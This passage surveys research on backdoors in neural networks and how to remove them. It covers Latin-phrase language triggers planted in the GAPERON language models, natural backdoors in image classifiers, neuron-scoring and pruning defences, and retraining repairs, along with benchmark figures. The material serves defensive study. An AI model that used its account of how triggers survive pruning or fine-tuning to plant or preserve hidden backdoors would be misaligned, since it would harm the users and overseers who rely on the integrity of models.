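Riaño and colleagues explain the pruning result by arguing that the backdoor shares neurons with normal work. An attacker who only supplies data never changes the weights directly, so they conclude that the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use. But attackers who also change the labels of their examples need not change the weights directly either, and Gu and colleagues found neurons devoted to the trigger in a network poisoned that way. There are two better reasons to expect sharing: the trigger is tied to the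 real features of the class, and these networks learned from clean data alone before they saw any poison. The pruning result is good evidence that the backdoor did not depend on dormant neurons in the pruned layer, but it doesn't show which neurons it did depend on.

Zhu and colleagues found something similar in ordinary image classifiers, where a backdoor attack that used correctly labeled images mostly survived fine-pruning but not fine-tuning. Shared neurons would explain why pruning didn't remove the backdoor, but not why fine-pruning, which includes fine-tuning, did worse than fine-tuning alone.

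### A language trigger in the GAPERON models

The most direct evidence of reuse in language models comes from GAPERON, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the models that respond to these phrases and compared them with the parts that normally determine the output language.

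They used activation patching, which works as follows. Run the model on a text that contains the real trigger and record its activations. Run it again with a fake trigger in the same place, but replace the activation of one component with the recorded one. If the French continuation becomes more likely, that component carries information about the trigger. The size of the effect is

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, one activation replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

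where y is the first token of the continuation. The texts came from 1,000 English passages and their translations. For each language there were ten fake triggers, also in Latin, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one.

Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers, one token position at a time, and found that the models put the trigger together early, within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. In most cases, information about the trigger gathered at the last token of the trigger phrase. They then patched the attention heads one by one and labeled the ten with the largest effect as trigger heads. To find ten language heads, they used the same method on text without a trigger, replacing activations from an English context with activations from a French or German one.

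The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the two lists as the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8B model, they shared five for French and six for German. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. Many of the shared heads also carry Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads are unlikely to be a by-product of the poisoning.

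The shared heads also seem to do the same job after a trigger as after ordinary text. For each model, Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the most overlap and compared its average outputs after a trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. They conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming separate circuits.

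The overlap does not fully support this conclusion. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads are not on the language list, and some of them may serve only the trigger. A backdoor that produces French also has to use whatever the model uses to write French, so some overlap near the output is expected. In the 8B model, the trigger heads are mostly in the upper third of the layers, long after the trigger has formed. The early part that recognises the Latin phrase could still be separate. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French signal crosses many of the 8B model's middle layers in a form that classifiers trained on ordinary French do not detect, before the last layer turns it into French words. Some parts of a backdoor may therefore be shared with normal processing while others are separate.

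Whether the shared heads matter for a repair depends on the language. Lasnier and colleagues found that ablating these heads made the models worse at predicting German continuations than ablating randomly chosen heads did, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. Removing them would therefore weaken both the backdoor and the models' ordinary German. For French, the same ablation made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models, with or without the trigger, so removing the heads would probably leave both the backdoor and ordinary French intact. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that training on so much French gave the models other ways to produce it. German made up less than 1% of the training text, according to *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026).

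The number of heads common to the French and German trigger lists grew with model size, from three in the 1B model to five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. These findings cover one family of models and one kind of behaviour, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A normal feature might also work as a trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the output of a classifier trained on these pictures towards "cat". The altered data could pass for a collection in which some cats happen to wear hats. Another of their triggers, a small tennis ball pasted onto a picture, can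 make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball" without any tampering with the training data.

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function that is 1 for inputs with some property and 0 for all others. A trigger detector fits this definition as well as a detector for cat ears does. They conclude that, without further assumptions, the line between trigger and feature is "largely artificial". The assumption they propose is that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. The strength of a feature is

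s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on k such examples, with a higher output meaning a more confident correct answer. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps the model a good deal with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. On this view a planted trigger differs from other features in degree.

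The three-neuron network also has a natural trigger, the mark k. Adding k to an F picture gives T a score of 95 and F a score of 10. Deleting the two backdoor weights lowers T's score only to 75. Pruning h3 would stop k from working as a trigger, but the network could then no longer recognize class T.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 downloaded models for such triggers and found 315. Nobody planted these triggers, which the researchers call natural backdoors, and many could equally well be called adversarial patches. Like a planted backdoor, each is a single fixed change that makes the model give one chosen answer on most inputs. The search adjusts a change to the input step by step until the model gives that answer, with a penalty on large changes. A trigger counted only if it was no larger than its planted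 counterpart.

A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels on a 224-by-224 picture made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures to the target class. In a model that rates film reviews, the word "tomatoes" could reverse the rating about 90% of the time. A trigger that replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class succeeded 99.95% of the time on average in 20 classifiers of small photographs, but it is debatable whether that is a fault in the model. Slight warping of the picture, which works well as a planted trigger, succeeded only 31.50% of the time.

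Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They constructed triggers on three models and tested them on five others that had different designs but were trained on the same pictures. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, probably because the models had learned the same superficial patterns. Clustering the activations separates inputs with many planted triggers from real members of the class, but it did not separate inputs with natural ones.

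Fine-pruning hardly helped against natural backdoors. With the loss of accuracy kept below 2%, patch triggers worked as well as before, and triggers that change the style of the whole picture worked only slightly less well. The test was harder than the usual one for planted backdoors, which only checks whether the one planted trigger still works. Tao and colleagues searched for new triggers after pruning and counted a natural backdoor as removed only if they found none.

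Although these triggers consist of normal features, the model does not necessarily need those features in their current form. Tao and colleagues also retrained a classifier on pictures with freshly generated patch triggers and correct labels. The success rate of patch triggers fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.07% to 91.04%. The triggers that replace half the picture still worked every time. In the three-neuron network, with the two backdoor weights already deleted, a repairer could reduce the h3-to-T weight from 100 to 30. A clean T picture would then score 5 for T and zero for the other classes, so the network would still classify it as T. An F picture with the mark k added would score 10 for F and 5 for T, so the network would classify it correctly as F.

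## Scoring neurons to decide which to prune

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean inputs, so it rarely removes neurons that the backdoor shares with the normal task. Since 2021, researchers have replaced average activation with scores meant to measure how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor. A defender who has the trigger can calculate these scores directly, but otherwise has to estimate them from clean inputs or from the weights. Even exact scores can lead a defender to prune the wrong neurons.

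### Scores for someone who has the trigger

The most direct test of a neuron is to prune it and measure what changes. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, do this with two losses. The clean loss is the network's average loss on ordinary inputs. The backdoor loss is its average loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's label counts as correct, so it is low as long as the backdoor works. If F is the network and F₋ᵢ is the same network without neuron i, then

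clean loss change of i = L_clean(F₋ᵢ) − L_clean(F)

backdoor loss change of i = L_backdoor(F₋ᵢ) − L_backdoor(F)

Plotting the clean loss change on the horizontal axis and the backdoor loss change on the vertical axis puts each neuron in one of four quadrants:

| | Clean loss falls without the neuron (left) | Clean loss rises without the neuron (right) |
|---|---|---|
| **Backdoor loss rises (top)** | Serves the backdoor and slightly hinders normal work | Shared neuron |
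| **Backdoor loss falls (bottom)** | Hinders both | Serves normal work only |

A repairer can prune the neurons at the top left without harming the network's normal performance. The difficult neurons are at the top right, where h1 and h2 of the three-neuron network belong. Li, Yu and Yi plotted the neurons of a backdoored ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. They say that a good set to prune is hard to find because of the shared neurons.

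Another score, the trigger-activated change, requires no pruning. It is the average difference that the trigger makes to a neuron's activation:

TAC_i = average over inputs x of [a_i(x with trigger) − a_i(x)]

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) treats this score as the ideal measure that other methods try to approximate. However, the score measures how a neuron responds to the trigger, not how much the wrong answer depends on that neuron. A neuron could respond strongly and have no influence on the attacker's class. The score also doesn't measure what the neuron contributes to normal work. In the three-neuron network, the trigger raises h1 and h2 by 1 each and doesn't change h3. The score therefore correctly identifies the neurons the backdoor uses, but it doesn't show that the network also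 needs them for normal work.

### Two neurons that hide each other

Even a repairer who has the trigger can't simply prune the neurons with the highest backdoor loss change, because the effects of pruning several neurons don't add up. Suppose the attacker's class must score more than 8 on a triggered picture to beat the strongest rival class, and two neurons each add 10 to its score. Pruning either one alone leaves a score of 10, so the attack still succeeds every time, but pruning both lowers the score to 0 and removes the backdoor.

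If these are the only two classes, the backdoor loss is ln(1 + e^(8 − s)), where s is the score of the attacker's class. The loss is almost zero with both neurons in place, 0.13 with one and 8.0 with neither. Each neuron's backdoor loss change is therefore only 0.13, and someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

The scores can also overstate how many neurons need pruning. If one neuron affects the attacker's class only through a second neuron, both have a high backdoor loss change, although pruning one of them is enough. The clean loss can be misleading too. If the network can recognise a cat using either of two neurons, each looks dispensable, but pruning both leaves the network unable to recognise cats.

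Testing every combination of neurons would show which ones to prune, but there are too many to test. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18. That makes about 11.6 million pairs, and the number of larger sets is vastly higher.

### Disturbing neurons to expose the backdoor

Most people repairing a backdoored network do not have the trigger, so Wu and Wang tried to activate the backdoor by changing the neurons instead of the input. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ must lie between −ε and ε, and search for the values that most increase the loss on clean pictures. Under the same limit ε, backdoored networks misclassified more pictures than a clean one. They assigned most of the misclassified pictures to the attacker's class, even though no picture contained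 the trigger.

The detector neuron in the made-up sign reader, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, shows how this can happen. It normally outputs zero for a yellow warning sign without a square. With ε = 0.4, the search can multiply the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6. The neuron's output for that sign becomes 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, the same as the sticker produced before the change, so the network classifies the warning sign as a speed limit.

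Adversarial Neuron Pruning looks for neurons that are sensitive in this way. It gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which scales the neuron's weights, and solves

minimise over m: α L(m, 0) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L(m + δ, ξ)

where L is the loss on clean pictures. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second penalises masks that leave it open to disturbance. The procedure alternates between one step that makes the disturbance worse and one that adjusts the masks, then prunes every neuron whose mask has fallen below 0.2. It needs no fine-tuning afterwards.

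Wu and Wang tested it in 2021 with 500 clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack success rate fell below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the other, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by an average of 1.47 percentage points.

A more thorough search for the disturbance can make the repair worse. Wu and Wang tested the method against a trigger that blends a second image into the whole picture. At ε = 0.4, a one-step search led to 233 pruned neurons and an attack success rate of 0.46%, while a ten-step search led to 296 pruned neurons and a rate of 31.34%. They explain that a strong disturbance makes too many neurons look suspicious. At ε = 0.1, extra steps helped, cutting the rate from 65.19% to 0.90%. Someone repairing a network without the trigger can't tell which of these outcomes has occurred. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the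 settings by testing them on a known backdoor, since the same settings worked against different attacks in their tests.

Their explanation also assumes that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs. The edge-detecting neuron described earlier adds at most 1 to the score for "speed limit" on a clean sign and 5 when the sticker is present. Scaling its output up by 40% raises its contribution on a clean sign to at most 1.4, so this shared neuron would hardly look sensitive on its own.

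### Looking for outliers in weights and stored statistics

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning needs no inputs at all. The researchers who proposed it in 2022 also introduced the trigger-activated change, and they assume that a small trigger can cause a large change in activation only through large weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. It limits how much the output can change when the input changes a little. For a single ReLU neuron with weights w, the constant can be no larger than ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. The method calculates such a constant for every channel and prunes the channels where it is abnormally large.

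Li, Yu and Yi report that this takes about a second for ResNet-18, but large weights can also serve the normal task. In the last convolutional layer of one backdoored network, they saw the method prune some neurons that only normal classification needed. A backdoor that adds up small contributions from many neurons might not produce any outliers.

Four of the same researchers looked for abnormal activations instead. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, study the values a neuron produces before ReLU, taking the highest value anywhere in the picture. In most neurons, these values form a single bell curve across the training data. In backdoor neurons, the poisoned pictures form a second one. If a share ρ of the data is poisoned, the distribution is

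(1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where N(μ, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Zheng and colleagues assume that μ and μ̂ are far apart only in backdoor neurons, and state that their methods work only where this is true.

The entropy-based method measures each neuron's differential entropy, h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a second bump lowers it. The method rescales every neuron's values to the same variance, calculates the entropy, and prunes neurons whose entropy is more than three standard deviations below their layer's average. It doesn't need a list of which training examples are poisoned, but it does need the poisoned training set, which people who download a finished model don't usually have.

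For them, Zheng and colleagues propose a variant that relies on batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations and stores their average and variance from training. If the training data contained poison, the stored values describe the mixture. The repairer runs clean pictures through the network and measures how far each neuron's real average μ and variance σ² are from the stored ones, μ̃ and σ̃², using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

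D = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − 1/2

The same three-standard-deviation rule identifies neurons with an unusually large D as candidates for pruning. Suppose clean pictures give a neuron an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the trigger raises the average to 5. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the stored average is 0.5, the stored variance is 3.25, and D is 0.28. With 1% poisoned, the stored average is 0.05, the stored variance is 1.25, and D is 0.012. The neuron then stands out much less from neurons whose stored values are slightly off for other reasons.

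In Zheng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with 10% poisoning and 500 clean pictures, this variant lowered the success rates of seven attacks to between 0.64% and 7.03% and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point each time. For some attacks, ten clean pictures were enough. The weakest result was on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass still worked 23.79% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this trigger separates the two bell curves less. They did not test attackers who edit the weights directly. Such an attacker could presumably also run clean data through the finished network to refresh the stored statistics, which would remove the discrepancy the method relies on.

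### Making the network forget its normal task

Instead of looking for traces of the backdoor, a repairer can erase the normal task and see what is left. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, assume that a network trained to get clean pictures wrong will lose its normal abilities before it loses the backdoor. The method has three steps:

1. Adjust all the weights θ to increase the loss on a few hundred clean pictures, and stop when accuracy is no better than guessing. Call the result θ̂.
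2. Freeze θ̂, give each filter a mask m between 0 and 1, and adjust only the masks to reduce the loss on the same pictures: minimise over m the loss L(m ⊙ θ̂), where ⊙ means that each mask scales its own filter.
3. Return to the original network and prune the filters whose masks ended up near zero.

The second step has to be coarser than the first, because if it could change every weight, it would undo the damage and the masks would be uninformative. Li, Lyu and colleagues say that the coarse repair forces the network to reuse backdoor neurons for normal work. A simpler explanation may be enough. They also report that after the first step the network tends to assign every clean picture to the attacker's class, so turning down the filters that produce that answer is an obvious way to reduce the loss.

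The method removed 41 neurons, fewer than one in a hundred, from a ResNet-18 backdoored with a patch trigger. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.20%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.40% to 92.22%. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 96.34% to 5.03%, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an average success rate of 14.25% in the same tests and usually had to remove more neurons.

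More clean data can make this repair worse too. When Li, Lyu and colleagues increased the set of clean pictures from 1% to 10% of the training data, accuracy after the repair fell from nearly 90% to less than 30% for some attacks. They suspect that triggers covering the whole picture resemble normal features, and that this makes the method start pruning normal neurons.

### Searching for a set of neurons

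None of these methods directly deals with two neurons that hide each other. Optimized Neuron Pruning, which Li, Yu and Yi introduced in 2024, tries to by testing neurons in a network that it has already partly pruned. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours the ones that score well. Here an action is pruning a few neurons, and the reward is

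exp(−clean loss change) − exp(−λ × backdoor loss change)

with λ balancing the two aims. In the earlier example, pruning one of the two neurons raises the backdoor loss by only 0.13, but pruning the other one afterwards raises it by another 7.9, and the reward reflects this.

Li, Yu and Yi observed that backdoor neurons tend to connect strongly to one another. To narrow the search, the method therefore links neurons that draw on the same neurons in the previous layer. It starts with the last layers and works backwards.

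The reward depends on the backdoor loss, so the method needs a trigger. It reconstructs one with Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, which finds the smallest change that makes the network assign clean pictures to each class, then picks the class that needs the smallest change. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.57% to 1.26%, and clean accuracy from 92.59% to 91.91%. With the real trigger, the results were 0.58% and 92.11%, only slightly better than with the reconstructed one in these networks. The difference might be larger in a network with natural backdoors, where the smallest change could be a trigger that nobody planted.

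The choice of layers also helped the method somewhat. Li, Yu and Yi searched only the last two blocks of layers for most attacks, but the whole network for two attacks whose triggers cover the entire picture. Someone repairing a network wouldn't know which kind of trigger to expect. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the method pruned 136 neurons, including some needed only for normal work. Fine-pruning removed 88 dormant neurons from that layer and none of the likely backdoor neurons.

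### Reconstructing what the trigger does

Iwahana and colleagues do not reconstruct the trigger itself, only its effect on the last hidden layer. For each class k, they calculate the smallest shift s that, when added to the activations of any clean picture, makes the network answer k:

minimise ½‖s‖² so that (w_k − w_j) · (x̂_i + s) ≥ 0 for every picture i and every other class j

where x̂_i is the list of activations for picture i and w_k the weights from that layer to class k. This kind of problem has a single best solution that standard software can find. They assume that a backdoor makes the attacker's class unusually easy to reach, so its shift should be unusually small. On CIFAR-10, the shift for the attacker's class was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations smaller than the average over all classes. In a clean network, no class was more than 1.48 below. The calculation assumes that the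 attacker chose only one class.

The resulting shift closely matched the real trigger-activated change, and it identified the neurons with the largest changes better than earlier methods did. Yet pruning by this more accurate score did not reliably repair the network on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate was 46.02% after pruning and 47.87% after the pruned network was fine-tuned. When Iwahana and colleagues instead used the same shift to retrain the network to answer correctly even with the shift added, the rate was 2.43%, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.73% to 92.24%.

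In one of their experiments on traffic signs, pruning lowered the success rate of a patch trigger to 0.30%, with clean accuracy at 94.51%, so the network seemed fully repaired. But after fine-tuning on clean pictures, the trigger worked 98.81% of the time. Either fine-tuning restored the pruned neurons or the remaining ones still contained most of the backdoor.

### Why later tests give worse results

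The success rates that researchers reported between 2021 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because the same methods did much worse when Iwahana and colleagues ran them again in 2025. Both comparisons below used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaged over six attacks, five of them the same in name:

| Method | Attack success, Li, Yu and Yi | Clean accuracy | Attack success, Iwahana and colleagues | Clean accuracy |
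|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.57% | 92.59% | 99.71% | 93.73% |
| Fine-pruning | 60.98% | 82.45% | 19.57% | 93.48% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 2.52% | 91.09% | 49.34% | 89.88% |
| Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | 2.71% | 91.10% | 29.33% | 75.73% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 1.48% | 91.82% | 62.65% | 93.56% |

A likely reason is that Li, Yu and Yi adjusted each method's settings to get the best result against each attack, as Li, Lyu and colleagues had done for the methods they compared with their own. Iwahana and colleagues chose settings for each dataset and kept them for all attacks. Only someone with triggered inputs can tell which settings work best against a particular backdoor, so the 2025 figures are probably closer to what a repairer would achieve. The two studies also used different pictures as triggers and different amounts of clean data, 1% of the training set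 in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The extra data may have helped fine-pruning, the only one of these methods that retrains the network.

The averages combine near-complete successes with near-complete failures. In the 2025 tests, Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced the success rates of three attacks to below 3% but left the other three above 91%. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning left four of the six above 87%. After Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, one network, whose trigger slightly warps the image, assigned almost every image to the attacker's class, with 10.23% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate.

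Results also varied with the network and the dataset. On ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, each of the three newer pruning methods in the table reduced average clean accuracy from 92.20% to 57.60% or lower. On Tiny ImageNet, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning cut the backdoors' success rate to 1.84% but also reduced accuracy from 62.16% to 52.56%.

### Backdoor neurons in known places

Attack success rates show whether a repair worked, but not whether it removed the right neurons. To test that, Xiao, Liu and colleagues built a database of 1,654 image classifiers in which they knew where the backdoor was (*BDefects4NN*, 2024). They chose a set of neurons in every layer of a clean network. For three kinds of attack, they trained only those neurons and the final classification layer on poisoned data. For a fourth, they replaced the chosen neurons with a small network, cut off from the rest,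 that they had trained separately to recognise the trigger.

The sets contained one or two neurons per layer, or 5%, 10% or 20% of each layer. Xiao and colleagues kept a network only if switching off the chosen neurons reduced the attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Of 2,640 candidates, 986 failed this test. The database is therefore biased towards backdoors that depend heavily on a known set of neurons, and ordinary poisoning may produce backdoors that are harder to trace to specific neurons.

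They then asked six methods to find the planted neurons, and measured the overlap as

overlap = (sum of r_i over the planted neurons found) × |B| / |B ∪ P|

where B is the set of planted neurons, P the set the method picked, and r_i the share that neuron i contributes to the backdoor. If a method picks ten neurons, ten are planted, and it gets five of equal importance right, the overlap is 0.5 × 10/15, or 33%.

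The average on CIFAR-10 was 17.64%. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning was best at 41.80%, followed by Adversarial Neuron Pruning at 36.05%. Ranking neurons by low activation, as fine-pruning does, scored 2.31%, partly because Xiao and colleagues applied it only to the layer before the output, while the planted neurons were in every layer. For most of the methods, the researchers specified how many neurons to pick in each layer, which someone repairing a real network would not know.

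Channel Lipschitzness Pruning's overlap fell from 81.83% when the backdoor used one or two neurons per layer to 18.80% when it used a fifth of each layer's neurons. This fits the method's assumption, because a backdoor that relies on only a few neurons needs unusually large weights in them. Adversarial Neuron Pruning's overlap stayed between 34% and 39% at every backdoor size.

### What pruning costs when a backdoor is spread out

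The same database gives the clearest evidence of which backdoors pruning can remove. The table below averages the CIFAR-10 results over four network designs. The "exact" column uses the figures that Xiao and colleagues label PFL. This appears to stand for perfect fault localisation, meaning that they pruned exactly the planted neurons. Each cell gives the fall in attack success rate, then the fall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

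| Planted neurons | Exact | Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two per layer | 95.3 / 0.0 | 94.9 / 0.4 | 80.3 / 9.4 |
| 5% of each layer | 83.9 / 13.4 | 79.4 / 16.6 | 92.9 / 4.8 |
| 10% | 90.9 / 24.2 | 59.4 / 45.7 | 89.1 / 15.0 |
| 20% | 94.8 / 45.8 | 27.2 / 54.0 | 78.2 / 35.1 |

A backdoor in one or two neurons per layer can be pruned with almost no loss, and a method that uses only the weights finds most of those neurons. When the backdoor occupies more neurons, pruning them causes a loss of 13 to 46 points, even if their locations are known exactly.

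However, pruning exactly the planted neurons does not always work best. When the backdoor used 5% of each layer, Adversarial Neuron Pruning weakened it more than exact pruning did and reduced accuracy by about a third as much, although the neurons it pruned had only a 39% overlap with the planted ones. A backdoor that runs through many layers may fail when a repairer breaks it in one place, without removing every neuron involved.

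The losses in the bottom row probably overstate the problem for ordinary backdoors. Those networks averaged about 59% to 72% clean accuracy before any repair, compared with about 90% for clean networks, so a buyer would have had good reason to reject them. Removing a fifth of the filters from every layer would also harm a network with no backdoor.

A backdoor can be easier to separate from a network's normal behavior in one layer than in another. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Wu and Wang pruned two neurons in the second layer and reduced the attack success rate to 0.43%, with 99.04% clean accuracy. Pruning 150 neurons in a later, fully connected layer left a success rate of 4.42% and only 92.48% accuracy. Someone who examined only the later layer would have greatly overestimated how entangled the backdoor was.

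The result of pruning can also depend on the method. One attack that Li, Lyu and colleagues tested deliberately makes the backdoor's features collide with those of normal classes. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed 199 neurons, which lowered clean accuracy from 94.67% to 81.97%, and the trigger still worked 74.75% of the time. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removed 155 neurons, after which the trigger worked 1.80% of the time and clean accuracy was 90.93%. So if pruning with one score lowers accuracy a lot and leaves the backdoor working, that is only weak evidence that no pruning method could have removed it with little loss of accuracy.

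Some backdoors are hard to remove even with the better scores. Li, Lyu and colleagues report that their method prunes inaccurately when 1% or less of the training data is poisoned, because the backdoor's features are then easier to hide among normal ones. They also found that in compact designs such as EfficientNet, the method reduces clean accuracy too much unless the network is fine-tuned afterward. Compact networks have fewer spare neurons, so a backdoor might have to share neurons with the network's normal functions.

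Xiao and colleagues also retrained the planted neurons on clean pictures instead of pruning them. Averaged over the four designs, the attack success rate fell by 90 to 95 points for sets of every size, including those that made up a fifth of each layer, and clean accuracy rose by one to two points.

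## Removing a backdoor by retraining

Xiao and colleagues knew which neurons to retrain, but someone who doesn't can retrain the whole network. Fine-tuning on clean examples often fails because the network already handles them well, which leaves almost no error to correct. Other ways of retraining create an error, for example by disturbing the weights, starting again from an untrained network or adding a trigger to the examples.

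### Fine-tuning that moves the weights further

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the neurons that respond most to a trigger also tend to have the largest weights. They fine-tune with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that keep working when something disturbs them. Each step goes as follows:

1. Find the change ε to the weights w that most increases the loss on a batch of clean pictures.
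2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the changed weights, w + ε.
3. Go back to w and adjust it using that gradient.

The method as a whole solves

minimise over w: max over ε of L(w + ε), with ‖ε / |w|‖ ≤ ρ

Dividing each change by the size of its weight allows large weights to change more, and ρ limits the total disturbance.

In the three-neuron network, suppose the disturbance raises the backdoor's h1-to-T weight from 20 to 34. On a clean F picture, T then scores 9 and F scores 10, so T's probability rises from about three in ten million to 27%. The gradient, now almost a million times larger, lowers the weight. The backdoor fails once both of its weights are below 15, although they might not fall that far if ρ is small.

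In tests on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the clean training data, sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced the average success rate of ten attacks to 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, the average success rate of eight attacks was 1.16%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.35% to 52.18%. Pruning the network before fine-tuning did not always help. The correct-label attack that had done well against fine-pruning succeeded 3.52% of the time after sharpness-aware fine-tuning alone, but 33.76% of the time when Zhu and colleagues pruned the network first.

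Those attackers had poisoned 10% of the training data. Min and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on 19 networks with 5% poisoning or less, and the attacks still succeeded 22.09% of the time on average and 84.37% in the worst case. They suspected that the final layer preserved the backdoor. As long as its weights turned certain activations into the attacker's class, they thought, retraining would change the earlier layers very little. Retraining only the final layer achieved nothing at poisoning rates of 1% and below. When they gave the final layer random weights, froze it and retrained everything else, the average attack success rate fell from 89.94% to 15.11%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.68% to 91.81%.

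Their full method, Feature Shift Tuning, also starts the final layer from random weights but trains the whole network, and solves

minimise L + α ⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

Here w is only the final layer's weights. The product ⟨w, w_old⟩ is large when the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones, so the penalty pushes the new weights away from their old values. In the three-neuron network, it would lower the two backdoor weights, and training on clean pictures would not raise them again. It would also lower the weights that the normal task needs, but errors on clean pictures would counteract that if α is small enough.

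On the same 19 networks, the average attack success rate fell to 0.52%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. One of the attacks is designed to mix the activations of triggered pictures with those of clean ones, and its success rate fell from 83.03% to 1.37%. A repair that changes enough of the network can therefore work even when the activations are entangled. Clean accuracy fell more on Tiny ImageNet, from 85.22% to 79.67%. Min and colleagues set α to 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet. They report that the exact value matters little within a wide range, which helps a repairer who can't measure the attack success rate.

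### Copying normal behaviour into a new network

MEDIC, the method of Xu and colleagues, discards the old weights altogether. It trains a new network with the same layers from scratch, using a small set of clean pictures (5% of the training data for CIFAR-10). So few pictures would normally produce a poor classifier. But the old network provides much more information about each picture than its label, because every neuron in the new network has a counterpart whose activation it can copy. Xu and colleagues add a copying loss to the usual classification loss:

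copying loss = average over clean x of Σ_i w_i(x) × ((f*_i(x) − f_i(x)) / σ_i)²

where f*_i(x) is the activation of neuron i in the old network, f_i(x) its activation in the new one, and σ_i the usual spread of that neuron's activations. The weight w_i(x) determines how much the copy has to match neuron i on picture x.

If all the weights are equal, the copy tends to include the backdoor. In the version of the made-up sign reader that has no detector neuron, yellow and a square each raise the score for "speed limit" a little. A network that copied every number exactly would learn the effect of yellow from clean signs with yellow on them and the effect of a square from clean signs with a square. With a sticker, the two increases would then add together, as before.

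MEDIC therefore copies mainly the activations that matter for each picture:

w_i(x) = √(A_i(x) × G_i(x))

A_i(x) is high when neuron i is unusually far from its average activation, and G_i(x) is high when a change in that activation would strongly affect the classification loss. The weight is high only when both are high. The method doesn't require identifying which neurons belong to the backdoor. If a neuron is shared, the new network copies its behavior on the clean pictures where that neuron matters, but has no examples of its response to the trigger to copy.

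In nine tests, MEDIC reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 8% on average, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. When Xu and colleagues gave all neurons equal weight, the average success rate was 36%, so copying selectively made a large difference. MEDIC had no advantage against a simple patch trigger, which succeeded 3.6% of the time after MEDIC and 3.2% after plain fine-tuning. It was much better against a correct-label attack, which succeeded 16.8% of the time after MEDIC and 89.2% after plain fine-tuning.

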